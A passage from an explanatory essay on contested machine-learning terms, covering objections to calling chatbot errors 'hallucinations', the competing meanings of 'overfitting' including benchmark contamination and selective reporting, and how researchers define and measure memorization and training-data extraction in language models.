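Some critics want to replace the word. Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu object that "hallucination" makes falsehoods look like lapses in a machine that otherwise reports the world accurately. As Pearson explains, they prefer "bullshit", meaning talk meant to sound right, without regard for the truth. Hicks and colleagues also argued for this term in 2024. By this definition, a chatbot's true answers are bullshit too, because it produces them the same way as its false ones.

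That is a reasonable description of a model that predicts likely text, but people who rely on the answers still need a word for the false ones. The description also fits poorly with models that abstain. On OpenAI's SimpleQA test, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini and gave far fewer wrong answers, so it seems odd to call both equally indifferent to the truth. Bergstrom and Ogbunu could answer that training has only changed which replies sound right. Even so, "bullshit" usually describes a person who doesn't care, so it suggests a mind about as strongly as "hallucination" does.

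Pearson would rather revive Baker and Kanade's sense, in which all the added detail is hallucinated, accurate or not. Using the word this way for chatbots would remind users that the same process produces true and false answers. This would work only if false answers had their own word, such as Baker and Kanade's "error". The bigger obstacle is that dictionaries have already recorded the other meaning, and Pearson concedes that it may be too late to change public usage.

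Naomi Klein objects to the word on political grounds. She argues that the "architects and boosters" of generative AI settled on "hallucination" because it lets them admit that their machines make mistakes while supporting the industry's favourite myths about those machines. Pearson sympathizes, but found the argument satisfying enough to suspect confirmation bias. The early papers don't support the idea of a deliberate plan, because Tait and Mjolsness used the word in the 1980s, long before companies sold chatbots.

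This answers a charge about where the word came from, but companies may still benefit from it now, and Pearson agrees that the term has been "a boon for hucksters". The evidence from legal tools is mixed. LexisNexis could advertise "hallucination-free" citations because the word has a narrow sense, but Magesh and colleagues used a broad sense against the company. The executive who wanted to abandon the term worked for Thomson Reuters.

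Østergaard and colleagues object to "hallucination" on medical grounds in a *Schizophrenia Bulletin* paper, one of several discussed in *AI Hallucinations*. They point out that an AI system has no sensory perceptions, so it can't perceive something that isn't there. They also argue that using the word for a machine's faults adds to the stigma of mental illness, particularly schizophrenia.

The word's history partly answers the first point. Grammarphobia traces the verb "hallucinate", meaning to be mistaken, to 1540, and the noun, meaning a false perception, only to 1646. A chatbot that gets a date wrong therefore hallucinates in the oldest English sense. But that sense is now uncommon, and its age does not address the concern about stigma.

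"Confabulation" does not imply perception, as "hallucination" does. In medicine it means filling gaps in memory with invented details, without intending to deceive. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted the term in its 2024 profile of generative AI. Maleki and colleagues note that it also has links to mental health, so it may carry some of the same stigma. They find "fabrication" more promising, although that can suggest an intention to deceive. Østergaard and colleagues suggest borrowing the names of reasoning errors, such as "hasty generalization", but that term describes a sweeping claim better than an invented court case.

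A new word would also need a definition. If LexisNexis had promised "confabulation-free" citations, the company could still have meant that every cited case exists, and Magesh and colleagues could still have objected that some cases don't support the answer.

### What the word does to trust and blame

Several of these objections assume that the label changes what the public thinks. Tshilidzi Marwala makes this claim explicitly in *The Concern Around Saying AI ‘Hallucinates’* (United Nations University, August 2025), arguing that "hallucination" leads people to imagine a flawed, human-like mind and shifts blame from developers to the machine. The article suggests "model confabulation" or "data-driven fabrication" instead, but gives no data on how people understand any of these terms.

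The survey by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues can't fill that gap, because its respondents worked in language processing and AI. A direct test would be to show several groups of ordinary users the same false answer, call it a hallucination for one group and an error or a fabrication for the others, and ask how much they trust the system and whom they blame. If Marwala's argument is right, the first group would blame the developer least.

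The reader whose question prompted Grammarphobia's article had read in the Times that chatbots hallucinate but wasn't persuaded. "To me, the chatbot is lying," the reader wrote, using a word that also attributes an intention to the machine.

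## Overfitting, from curve fitting to benchmark scores

Researchers use the term "overfitting" mainly among themselves, so newspapers seldom have to explain it. But researchers don't all mean the same thing by it, and in some recent work it refers to something harmless.

The idea of overfitting comes from fitting curves to measurements. A scientist with ten measurements scattered around a straight line can draw a line that passes close to all of them, or a curve that goes through every one. The curve matches the ten measurements better, but it also follows their errors, so it will usually predict an eleventh measurement worse than the line does.

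### Two definitions and two models

The curve fits the old measurements much better than a new one, and a simpler model would have predicted the new one better. *What is overfitting?*, a short philosophical abstract, distinguishes two definitions of overfitting, one for each of these facts. In the gap sense, a model overfits if its test error is much higher than its training error, and the researcher decides what counts as much higher. In the complexity sense, a model overfits if a simpler model generalizes better in the same setting.

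The curve overfits in both senses, but a model can also overfit in one sense and not the other. Suppose model A has a training error of 0% and a test error of 5%, while model B, which is simpler, has 6% and 7%. A's generalization gap is 5 percentage points and B's is 1, so A overfits in the gap sense. It doesn't overfit in the complexity sense, because the simpler model predicts worse. Choosing the model with the smaller gap would mean picking B, which is the worse choice because it makes seven mistakes per hundred new examples and A makes five.

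The opposite can happen too. Model C is more complex than B and has errors of 6% and 7.5%. Its gap is only 1.5 points, so few people would say it overfits in the gap sense, but B predicts better.

The complexity sense also needs a measure of complexity, and counting parameters can mislead. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of the curves y = sin(αx), which have one parameter, α, while a straight line has two. The sine curves are simpler by parameter count, but they are far more flexible. Large values of α pack the waves so tightly that the curves can separate any number of suitably placed points into two groups, in every possible way.

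Formánek (2025), in *Generalization (or Overfitting)*, lists six definitions of overfitting from statistics and machine learning and condenses them to three: the model doesn't generalize, it is too complex and doesn't generalize, or its training error is lower than expected. The third definition can apply before anyone has tested the model. If 3% of model A's training labels are wrong, a training error of 0% means that A has reproduced the wrong labels too.

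### New outcomes or new inputs

Many neural networks with zero training error generalize well, although a standard statistics textbook warns that such a model "will typically generalize poorly". Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, attributes part of this conflict to a change in what researchers ask a model to predict. Much of classical statistics was about predicting new outcomes at the same inputs used to fit the model, whereas machine learning tests a model on new inputs.

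Suppose a farmer grows wheat in four fields. Each field yields 6 tonnes on average, but in any given year its yield is equally likely to be 1 tonne higher or 1 tonne lower by chance. Last year the fields yielded 5, 5, 7 and 7 tonnes. A model that always predicts 6 is off by 1 tonne for every field. An interpolating model, which fits the training data exactly, predicts 5, 5, 7 and 7.

Next year, in the same four fields, each of the interpolating model's predictions will be either exactly right or off by 2. Its squared error is therefore 0 or 4, which averages 2, while the model that always predicts 6 has a squared error of 1. If the noise has variance σ², the general result is:

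expected squared error of an interpolating model at the same inputs = σ² + σ² = 2σ²

One σ² comes from next year's luck, which no model can predict, and the other from last year's luck, which the model has copied. All interpolating models make the same predictions at the old inputs, so they all have this error. In this setting, fitting noisy data exactly is always harmful.

For a field that wasn't in the data, interpolating models can differ. Imagine two models that each add a shared number to a separate adjustment for every field they have seen. One uses 6 as the shared number, with adjustments of −1, −1, +1 and +1. The other uses 0, with adjustments of 5, 5, 7 and 7. Both fit last year's yields exactly. A new field has no adjustment, so one predicts 6 tonnes for it and the other predicts none. Their average squared errors are:

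| Model | Last year's yields | Same fields next year | New fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 plus adjustments | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 plus adjustments | 0 | 2 | 37 |

The second model in the table fits all the noise, yet it predicts new fields as well as any model can. *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024), a statistician's online notebook, makes the same point about the 2σ² result, which can't be used to distinguish between interpolating models even though "some interpolators will do decidedly better than others" at new inputs.

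Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, can behave somewhat like the model with 6 and adjustments. Curth explains that an interpolating forest returns the known outcome at a training input but averages several nearby outcomes at a new one. Its predictions spike sharply at the training examples and are smoother elsewhere.

New inputs can also make matters worse. Curth tested nearest-neighbour models, which predict the average outcome of the k training examples most similar to the new one. A smaller k makes the model more complex. According to the textbook bias–variance tradeoff, a more complex model has less bias (its average prediction over many training samples is closer to the truth) but more variance (its predictions change more from one training sample to another).

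The bias-variance tradeoff held when Curth tested the nearest-neighbour models at their training inputs. With k = 1, each training input is its own nearest neighbour, so there is no bias. But a new input's nearest neighbour is a different point, whose value may be quite different. In Curth's simulation, with 100 training examples and five input variables, raising k from 1 towards 10 reduced both bias and variance, so the tradeoff failed without a large network, in one of the simplest methods in statistics.

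The older worry is still justified wherever the same input occurs more than once. Curth's examples include data recorded so coarsely that different people have the same input, as when a survey replaces exact ages with two age groups. A model that has fitted one person's outcome exactly will then predict the same outcome for the others.

### Double descent

The textbook account predicts a U-shaped curve. As a model gets more complex, its test error first falls because the model captures more of the real pattern, then rises because it captures more of the noise. Sterkenburg and colleagues recount how Belkin and colleagues extended this curve in 2019 by training neural networks, decision trees and combinations of models at increasing sizes. Test error followed the U until the models were just large enough to fit their training data perfectly, a size called the interpolation threshold. Beyond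 that size, test error fell a second time, sometimes below its earlier minimum. This pattern is called double descent.

At the threshold, there is typically only one setting of the parameters that fits every example, and it has to fit all the noise too, even if its predictions become extreme. A larger model has many such settings, and common training procedures tend to pick one with small parameter values. In the wheat example, a model with four adjustments and no shared number has only one way to fit the four yields, and it predicts a yield of zero for a new field. With a shared number as a fifth parameter, the model can fit the yields in many ways. A procedure that minimizes the sum of the squared adjustments sets the shared number to 6, and the error for new fields drops from 37 to 1.

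Double descent can't appear when researchers test a model at the same inputs it was trained on. Curth fitted linear regressions to 100 examples with more and more input variables. Once the models had enough variables to fit every example exactly, their test error at the training inputs stayed flat, because all such models make the same predictions there, while their error at new inputs fell again. Statisticians who mostly studied error at the training inputs were unlikely to notice this second descent.

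Researchers also dispute whether the number of parameters belongs on the horizontal axis. In earlier work, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar instead counted "effective" parameters, which measure how flexibly a model behaves when it makes a prediction. When they did, the double descent curves for trees, boosting and linear regression became U-shaped again. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that this analysis didn't cover deep learning.

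Double descent matters less in practice than its fame suggests. Jeffares and van der Schaar argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) that it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Developers usually apply some form of regularization, such as penalizing large parameters or stopping training early, and suitable regularization removes the peak.

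### Can overfitting be benign?

In 2020 Bartlett and colleagues called the good performance of some interpolating models "benign overfitting". They studied linear regression and worked out when a model can fit noisy data perfectly and still predict almost as well as possible. Roughly, the model needs many directions in which its parameters can change to fit the noise with little effect on new predictions. The separate adjustments in the wheat model provide such directions, since each fits the chance variation in one field and has no effect on predictions for a new field.

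Curth objects that "benign overfitting" contradicts itself, because "overfitting" already implies bad predictions. (Curth calls this a "tautology", but argues that the two words conflict.) Formánek likewise warns that the new use contradicts older, "decidedly negative" concepts. Curth prefers "benign interpolation", which Sterkenburg and colleagues adopted in 2026. Another group had already proposed "harmless interpolation" in 2020. "Interpolation" describes only the fit to the training data, so adding "benign" or "harmful" creates no contradiction.

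"Benign overfitting" is contradictory in the complexity sense, where a model overfits only if a simpler one would have done better, but not in the gap sense. Curth cites a measure from the statisticians Efron and Tibshirani, test error minus training error, as evidence that overfitting can't be benign. But by that measure the wheat model with 6 and adjustments has a gap of 1, even though no model can predict new fields better.

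Noise makes a gap between training and test error unavoidable for a classifier that fits its training data perfectly. Sterkenburg and colleagues show that if even the best possible classifier gets 10% of new examples wrong, this gap must be at least 10 percentage points, however much training data there is. *What is overfitting?* similarly concludes that benign overfitting is puzzling only to someone who expects simpler models to generalize better.

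The new use has made "overfitting" a less negative word for some researchers. In *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?*, Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk (2021) write that people traditionally associate interpolating noisy data with "detrimental overfitting", which suggests that overfitting is not always detrimental.

The new name doesn't explain the phenomenon, but in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that the explanation is decades old and that it was never special to neural networks. Zhang and colleagues had drawn attention to the puzzle in 2017 by showing that neural networks could fit random labels. One of Wilson's examples is a polynomial with powers of x up to 150 and a penalty that increases for higher powers. It uses a simple curve where the data allow one, but it can also fit pure noise. Wilson traces double descent back to work by Opper and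 colleagues in 1989 or earlier.

For an explanation, Wilson turns to guarantees of this form, given here for error rates:

R(f) ≤ R_S(f) + √[(ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

R(f) is the expected error on new data, R_S(f) is the training error and n is the number of training examples. P(f) is a weight that the researcher gives to the model f before seeing the data, and the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If P(f) is larger for models that can be stored in a small file, a huge network gets a good guarantee as long as it fits the data and compresses well. Wilson cites a related guarantee that, with at least 95% probability, a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

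Sterkenburg and colleagues, however, know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual model to good generalization, and the classical theorems concern whole classes of models. In their view, the newer accounts rely on the good reputation of "simplicity" in place of a proof. Their position is closer to Wilson's than it looks, because Wilson's formula works for any weights fixed in advance. If a researcher gave a high weight to one very complicated model and it fitted the data, the guarantee for it would be equally good. The theorem is sound, but it doesn't justify the researcher's choice of weights, which is where simplicity enters.

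### Recht's case against the textbook

Ben Recht, a co-author of the study that rebuilt the ImageNet test set, wants to drop much of the textbook account of overfitting. In the blog post *Overfitting to theories of overfitting*, Recht (2025) accepts the formula that splits squared error into bias, variance and noise but denies that it implies a tradeoff, because neither bias nor variance has to rise when the other falls, and both can be zero. Recht considers it "downright harmful" to tell students that they need fewer parameters than data points.

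In another post, Recht calls familiar lessons "terrible advice", including the claims that perfect interpolation prevents generalization and that good prediction balances bias and variance. His alternative is to collect as much data as possible, split it into a training set and a test set, find as many models as possible that interpolate the training set, and choose the one with the lowest test error.

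This procedure would work for the wheat models. Both models with adjustments interpolate, and testing them on a few new fields would be enough to reject the one that predicts no wheat. The procedure doesn't explain why some interpolating models are good, and Recht admits that there is "a lot of magic happening" when researchers search for them. It would also exclude model B for its 6% training error. Excluding B does no harm here, but it would if B had the lower test error. The warning against interpolation still holds for inputs that recur, because an interpolating model's predictions repeat the noise in the old outcomes.

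Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, object to researchers using "overfitting" as an explanation. People say that a model overfitted to its training data when it does badly on unfamiliar data, and that it adapted when it does well. Raginsky and Recht call this "terminological drift", because it mixes claims that anyone can check, such as the difference between two measured errors, with claims about an underlying distribution that nobody can observe. If overfitting just means having a large gap between the two errors, then saying that model A has a 5-point gap because it overfitted adds nothing to the measurement.

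### Fitting the test set by reuse

Recht also lists the warning not to use a test set too often as bad advice. That warning concerns another sense of "overfitting", in which the researchers' choices rather than the model's parameters fit the data too closely.

Suppose a hundred teams test their models on the same thousand photographs and each team keeps whatever raises its score. No model has trained on those photographs. But some changes raise the score by luck, and the teams keep them along with the real improvements. After a few years the best published score may be too good to be true. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, call this adaptive overfitting and measure it by the adaptivity gap:

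adaptivity gap = expected loss on new data − loss on the reused test set

The adaptivity gap does not include training error, so a model can have a gap of 2 points whether its training error is 0% or 10%.

The blog post *train test split* (2025) simulates the effect on a small scale. The simulation generated 400 training examples and 100 test examples, trained 24 versions of a model and recorded the best test accuracy. The data came from a known rule, so that version's true accuracy could be measured on a large new sample. Over 600 repetitions, the best score exceeded the true accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on average, and by at least 2 points in 43% of cases.

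Real benchmarks have shown less overfitting. Recht and colleagues attributed most of the drop in accuracy on their rebuilt test sets to harder images rather than to reuse of the original ones, because newer models lost less accuracy than older models.

A rebuilt test set never matches the original exactly, which makes it hard to separate the effects of reuse from those of different images. Roelofs and colleagues avoided this problem by studying Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. Kaggle divides each test set into two parts, usually at random. Competitors see their scores on the public part each time they submit, but learn their scores on the private part only when the competition ends. If they have overfitted to the public part, their private scores should be lower than their public scores.

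The researchers examined 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the 34 that used accuracy as the score, public and private results almost always agreed closely. The most popular of these received 35,247 submissions and showed little sign of overfitting, even among the top tenth of submissions. In another, the top submissions scored about 1 point higher in public than in private. Gaps between the two scores were larger than chance alone would often produce, particularly among the best submissions, so some adaptive overfitting probably occurred, but it was too small to change the conclusions of the competitions.

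Five accuracy competitions had larger gaps, and all had some other problem. In one, the organizers hadn't split the data at random, and another had a public test set of only 90 examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against reuse. That fits the simulation, which had 100 test examples. With 10,000, chance would shift each score only about a tenth as much, and picking the best of 24 scores would inflate the result much less.

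If reusing a test set inflates every model's score by 2 points, the ranking stays the same, so a developer can still use the benchmark to find the best model. But a hospital that uses the scores to estimate how many errors a model will make will expect too few. *train test split* counts the inflated scores in its simulation as overfitting, but expects that Recht wouldn't if the ranking stayed the same. The post recommends describing the effect of repeated testing instead of calling it overfitting.

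According to the same post, Recht uses "overfitting" for three different problems. Statistical overfitting comes from chance in a finite test set, adaptive overfitting comes from reusing that set, and contextual overfitting comes from a difference between the training data and the new data. The drop on the rebuilt ImageNet test set is evidence against adaptive overfitting but might count as contextual overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues call "overfitting" an umbrella term for any unwanted drop in performance. They leave drops due to distribution shift out of their study, though they suspect these are the more pressing problem.

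### "Overfitted to the benchmark"

Hardt reports a common complaint that researchers "overfit to benchmarks" over time. For language models, the complaint covers several practices, some of which have little to do with reusing a test set. For example, a model's training data may include web pages that contain the test questions and their answers, whereas a Kaggle competitor learns only one number from each submission.

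Imagine three models that each score 80% on a public benchmark of 500 programming problems:

- Model P's training data included 200 of the problems with their solutions, which is contamination. P reproduces those solutions and solves two thirds of the other 300 problems.
- Model Q never saw the problems, but its developer trained it on thousands of others in the same format.
- Model R is the best-scoring of 20 equally good versions, each of which can really solve 76.5% of such problems. If luck affects each version's score independently, the best of the 20 will score about 80%. The developer publishes only that score.

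Critics could call all three overfitted to the benchmark. New tests would separate them (the figures for Q on other work, and the assumption that this work is equally hard for P and R, are part of the example):

| Model | Benchmark | New problems of the same kind | Other programming work |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 67% | 67% |
| Q | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| R | 80% | 76.5% | 76.5% |

New problems are the right remedy when a model has overfitted to a benchmark, as long as the evaluators keep them out of its training data. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), by Zhang, Da and colleagues, describes an early experiment of this kind. It used GSM1k, a set of more than 1,000 new arithmetic problems that people wrote to match the public benchmark GSM8k. Accuracy was up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and several families of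 models did worse at almost every size. The strongest models of the time lost little, which suggests that the new problems weren't much harder.

Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to have larger drops in score, which suggests that they had memorized some of those problems. But the correlation was moderate, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. Some developers may also have trained their models on close imitations of the old problems.

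New problems of the same kind wouldn't reveal Q's limits. An evaluator would have to test it on different work, such as adding a feature instead of fixing a bug. Whether those limits count as a fault depends on what the score is supposed to measure. The 80% score accurately reflects how often Q fixes bugs in this format, but it overstates Q's general programming ability.

R's developer could correct the score by testing the chosen version once more on new problems, much as Kaggle does with its private test data. The developer could also publish all 20 results, so readers could see how much choosing the best one might have inflated the score.

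*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, found selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 equally good versions had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring one would appear about 20 points better than it was. In practice, some of its lead would come from real differences between the versions.

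The paper also found an advantage like Q's. Companies whose models appeared more often in the Arena received more of its data, and in an experiment, training on such data more than doubled a model's win rate on a related test. Singh and colleagues describe the combined result as overfitting to the Arena. Publishing the results of all 27 versions would reveal the selective reporting but would not change the unequal access to data.

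Some benchmark failures aren't overfitting in any of these senses. SWE-bench Verified gives models 500 real problems to fix in open-source software and runs the projects' own tests on the results. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024 but said in February 2026 that it had lost its value, as Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

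Contamination raises scores, and tests that reject correct solutions lower them. Together, they can put a contaminated model ahead of a more capable one. If a test requires a function name that the problem description never mentions, a model that has seen the original solution can supply the name, but a model that solves the problem by itself will probably fail. If 50 of the 500 problems have such tests, a model that solves every problem correctly but can't guess the hidden details will score 90%, and a contaminated model may score higher. Replacing the problems would remove the contaminated model's advantage only until the new ones leaked. If the same defect were as common in the new tests, the more capable model would still score 90%.

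## Memorization in learning theory and in language models

Learning theorists study whether a model has memorized the labels of its training examples, and they have found that memorizing them can make the model more accurate. Privacy researchers study whether a language model has memorized text that a stranger could extract, such as someone's phone number. Tests from the two fields can give opposite results for the same text.

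### Learning random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 training images with labels drawn at random from the same ten categories, so a truck might be labeled a frog. This left image classifiers nothing to learn except the individual examples. The researchers then trained standard networks on these images without changing any settings.

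The network that labelled 86% to 89% of the test images correctly after training on the true labels also learned every training label when the labels were random. After that training, it labelled only 9.78% of the test images correctly, about as many as guessing would. On ImageNet, a larger network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. Networks could even learn labels for images made of random pixels.

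Theorists had hoped to explain good test results by showing that training keeps a network effectively simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that the random labels undermine this, because a network limited to simple rules would have had a high training error on them, but the actual error was close to zero.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks could memorize an entire dataset, but they didn't define "memorize". The missing definition matters little when the labels are random, because no pattern connects the images with their labels. But a perfect training score on true labels may come from patterns, memorized exceptions or both.

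Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, replied that networks learn real data differently from noise. They used "memorization" for whatever a network does when it trains on noise. In one experiment, they trained a network from 100 random starting points, with a single pass through the data each time. The network got some real examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, while random examples differed much less in difficulty. Examples should be about equally hard for a network that stores them one by one, so the uneven results suggest that the network was using patterns shared by many real images.

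They also gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. Networks therefore seem to learn simple patterns first and memorize later. The experiments provide less evidence about what a network has memorized by the end of training, and they don't identify which images it memorized.

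### When memorizing a label helps

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, offered what may be the first formal definition for individual labels:

memorization = P(correct label, with the example in training) − P(correct label, without it)

P stands for probability, since training involves chance and can produce a different model each time. Suppose models label a photograph of a truck correctly 100% of the time when they have trained on it and 95% of the time when they haven't. The value is 0.05, because they learn nearly all they need from photographs of other trucks. If the rates for a strange vehicle are 100% and 10%, the value is 0.9. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorized if its value is above some fixed level, such as 0.5.

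The average of this value over the examples and over possible training sets equals the expected generalization gap, so it can be estimated by subtracting test accuracy from training accuracy. The estimate is about 0.90 (100% minus 9.78%) for the network that learned random labels, and between 0.11 and 0.14 with the true labels.

If the classifier with 1,000 training photographs and a test error of 8% is typical, the photographs have an average memorization value of about 0.08, or about 80 in total. If no value is negative, fewer than 160 photographs can have a value above 0.5. By Feldman's definition, the person who concluded from the perfect score that the classifier had memorized its photographs was therefore wrong about at least 840 of them.

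Feldman then argued that the most accurate models have to memorize. A training set of 50,000 animal photographs might include only one of a certain rare bird. Remembering its label will be useful fairly often if such birds appear in one photograph in 50,000, but almost never if they appear in one in five million. A single photograph isn't enough to determine which is true. If the data have a long tail, meaning a few common kinds of example and a great many rare ones, the useful rare kinds together make up a substantial share of future photographs. A model can get those right only by memorizing the useless ones too.

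Feldman calculated how much a model's error increases if it doesn't memorize, for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds. The second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. Each of these that the model gets wrong adds about 0.47/50,000 to its expected error on new data. A model that guesses their labels among ten equally common classes gets nine tenths of them wrong, so its expected error increases by 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points. The best achievable error in this case is about 15%.

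The argument also applies to some wrong labels. If the only photograph of a kind has the wrong label, the model usually has no better guess. But if there are many other photographs of that kind, the model can learn the right label from them, and memorizing the wrong one can make its predictions worse. This offers one reason why a network that fits noisy labels may still predict well, which some researchers call benign overfitting.

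Experiments also support this. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), which Feldman wrote with Chiyuan Zhang, reports that networks memorize outliers and mislabelled images, but also images that significantly improve accuracy on similar test images. Preventing memorization can reduce accuracy. Differentially private training limits how much any one example can affect the model, so the model can't memorize individual labels. Feldman cites a study in which such training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. Private training also adds random noise, which may account for part of the drop.

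### From labels to leaked text

Privacy researchers had already given "memorization" a negative sense. In *The Secret Sharer* (2018), Carlini and colleagues wrote that "unintended memorization" occurs when a model may reveal training examples that are irrelevant to its task and can't improve its accuracy. They then shortened the term to "memorization". Their definition excludes the rare bird, because remembering its label might improve accuracy. To test for this kind of memorization, they inserted random sequences into the training data and measured how strongly the trained model revealed them.

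According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, Carlini and colleagues tested Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence. They found that memorization began early in training and was not correlated with overfitting. This finding and Feldman's result that average memorization equals the expected generalization gap can both be true, because a model that memorizes one secret among a million e-mails raises the average by at most one millionth.

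*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) defined memorization in terms of what a model can output. A string is "k-eidetic memorized" if it can be extracted from the model and appears in at most k training examples, with each web page counted as one example. Learning a word's spelling is no cause for concern because the word appears on so many pages, but a city's zip code may appear on only a few.

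The most common test of memorization today is discoverable extraction. A researcher splits a training text into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each, gives the model the prefix, and checks whether the model continues with the exact suffix. The test usually uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so repeated runs give the same result.

Extraction is narrower than memorization. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) uses "extraction" for reconstructing training data in a model's output, and "memorization" for reconstructing it by examining the model in any way. A model may therefore have memorized a text even if attempts to extract it fail.

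### Other ways to measure memorized text

Tests that search a model's output for training text mostly find passages that occur many times in the training data. To find rarer material, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues adapted Feldman's definition to documents in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021). They trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, so roughly 100 models had seen any given document and 300 hadn't. A document's score is the difference between the two groups' accuracy in predicting its next token.

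A notice written in capital letters scored 0.65. An article about new stock options scored only 0.04, because models that weren't trained on it were trained on nearly identical ones. Among about 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates, the score tended to fall as the number of copies rose, with a correlation of −0.39. In text-matching tests, by contrast, a model is more likely to reproduce a text that appeared many times in its training data.

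Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, dealt with another weakness of the standard test. Chatbots usually draw their tokens at random, and a user can ask again. If a model produces a certain suffix with probability q on each attempt, then

probability of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

In one example, greedy decoding reproduced 36 tokens of a 50-token suffix, then chose a wrong token because the right one was only the second most probable. Random sampling would produce the whole suffix 16.2% of the time. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of 10,000 e-mail passages from the model Pythia 2.8B, while sampling with enough attempts could extract 9.04%.

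The choice of test can also reverse a comparison between models. Greedy decoding extracted more training data from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B. With repeated sampling, GPT-Neo had the higher extraction rate at every number of attempts. A developer who used only the greedy test would wrongly pick GPT-Neo as the safer model.

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, wanted a measure that courts and regulators could use. They count a training text as memorized if a prompt shorter than the text can make the model produce it exactly:

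compression ratio = tokens in the text / tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it

If a 5-token prompt makes a model produce a 25-token quotation, the ratio of quotation length to prompt length is 5, and any ratio above 1 counts as memorization. The measure is meant to expose models that only appear to have forgotten something. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a model to forget facts about invented authors. After 16 steps, it could no longer complete any of the answers about them exactly, but short prompts could still make it produce a considerable share of those answers.

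### Counting to one hundred and recalling a phone number

Suppose a language model's training data include the numbers from one to one hundred on thousands of web pages and a woman's phone number on just one.

Any good model given the first fifty numbers will write the other fifty, so the list passes the test for discoverable extraction. But the list has almost no counterfactual memorization, because leaving out one of the pages would make no difference to the model. A model that had never seen the full list could probably write it by following the pattern.

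Given the words before the phone number, the model produces the right number with probability 0.30. Without that page in its training data, the probability would be almost zero, so the counterfactual difference is about 0.30. (This measures performance by the probability of the full phone number, not the share of correct tokens.) Greedy decoding may miss the number because a wrong digit may be more probable at some point, but ten samples will include it at least once with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

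For the compression ratio, suppose the list takes 200 tokens and a ten-token instruction to count produces it, while the phone number takes six tokens:

| Measure | One to one hundred | Phone number |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding from a prefix | extracted | may be missed |
| At least once in ten samples | almost certain | 97% |
| Counterfactual difference | almost 0 | 0.30 |
| Compression ratio | at least 20 | above 1 only if five tokens or fewer are enough |

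The woman cares only about the phone number, but the greedy test and the compression ratio may both flag the list and miss the number. Schwarzschild and colleagues call prompts such as "count from 1 to 1000" a grey area and set them aside because they focus mainly on creative works. Feldman's suggested cut-off of 0.5 would miss the number too. It suits a classifier that gives one answer per image, but is too high for a secret that people can ask for repeatedly.

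Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, propose comparing each result with the model's result on similar text it wasn't trained on. For the phone number, a researcher could use the numbers of people who aren't in the training data. If the model almost never produces those, 0.30 is strong evidence of memorization. For the list, the comparison might be the numbers from 74,301 to 74,400, which the model can probably write just as reliably. If so, its success with one to one hundred is no evidence of memorization.

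They tested this on Wikipedia with a model whose training data are public. With greedy decoding, the model reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of passages from its training data. They estimated from later articles that ordinary predictability accounted for 1.84%, about a quarter of that rate. For 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so long matches are much better evidence of memorization than short ones.

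The same comparison casts doubt on the compression test. Schwarzschild and colleagues never found a shorter prompt for text outside the training data. But Cooper and colleagues found one for a statement that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the training data for their model, Llama 2, had been collected. They conclude only that a short prompt isn't enough to prove that Llama 2 has memorized a famous quotation. Their own method needs suitable text for comparison, which isn't always available. For example, there are no new stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to compare with his Sherlock Holmes stories.

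### Memorization in bits

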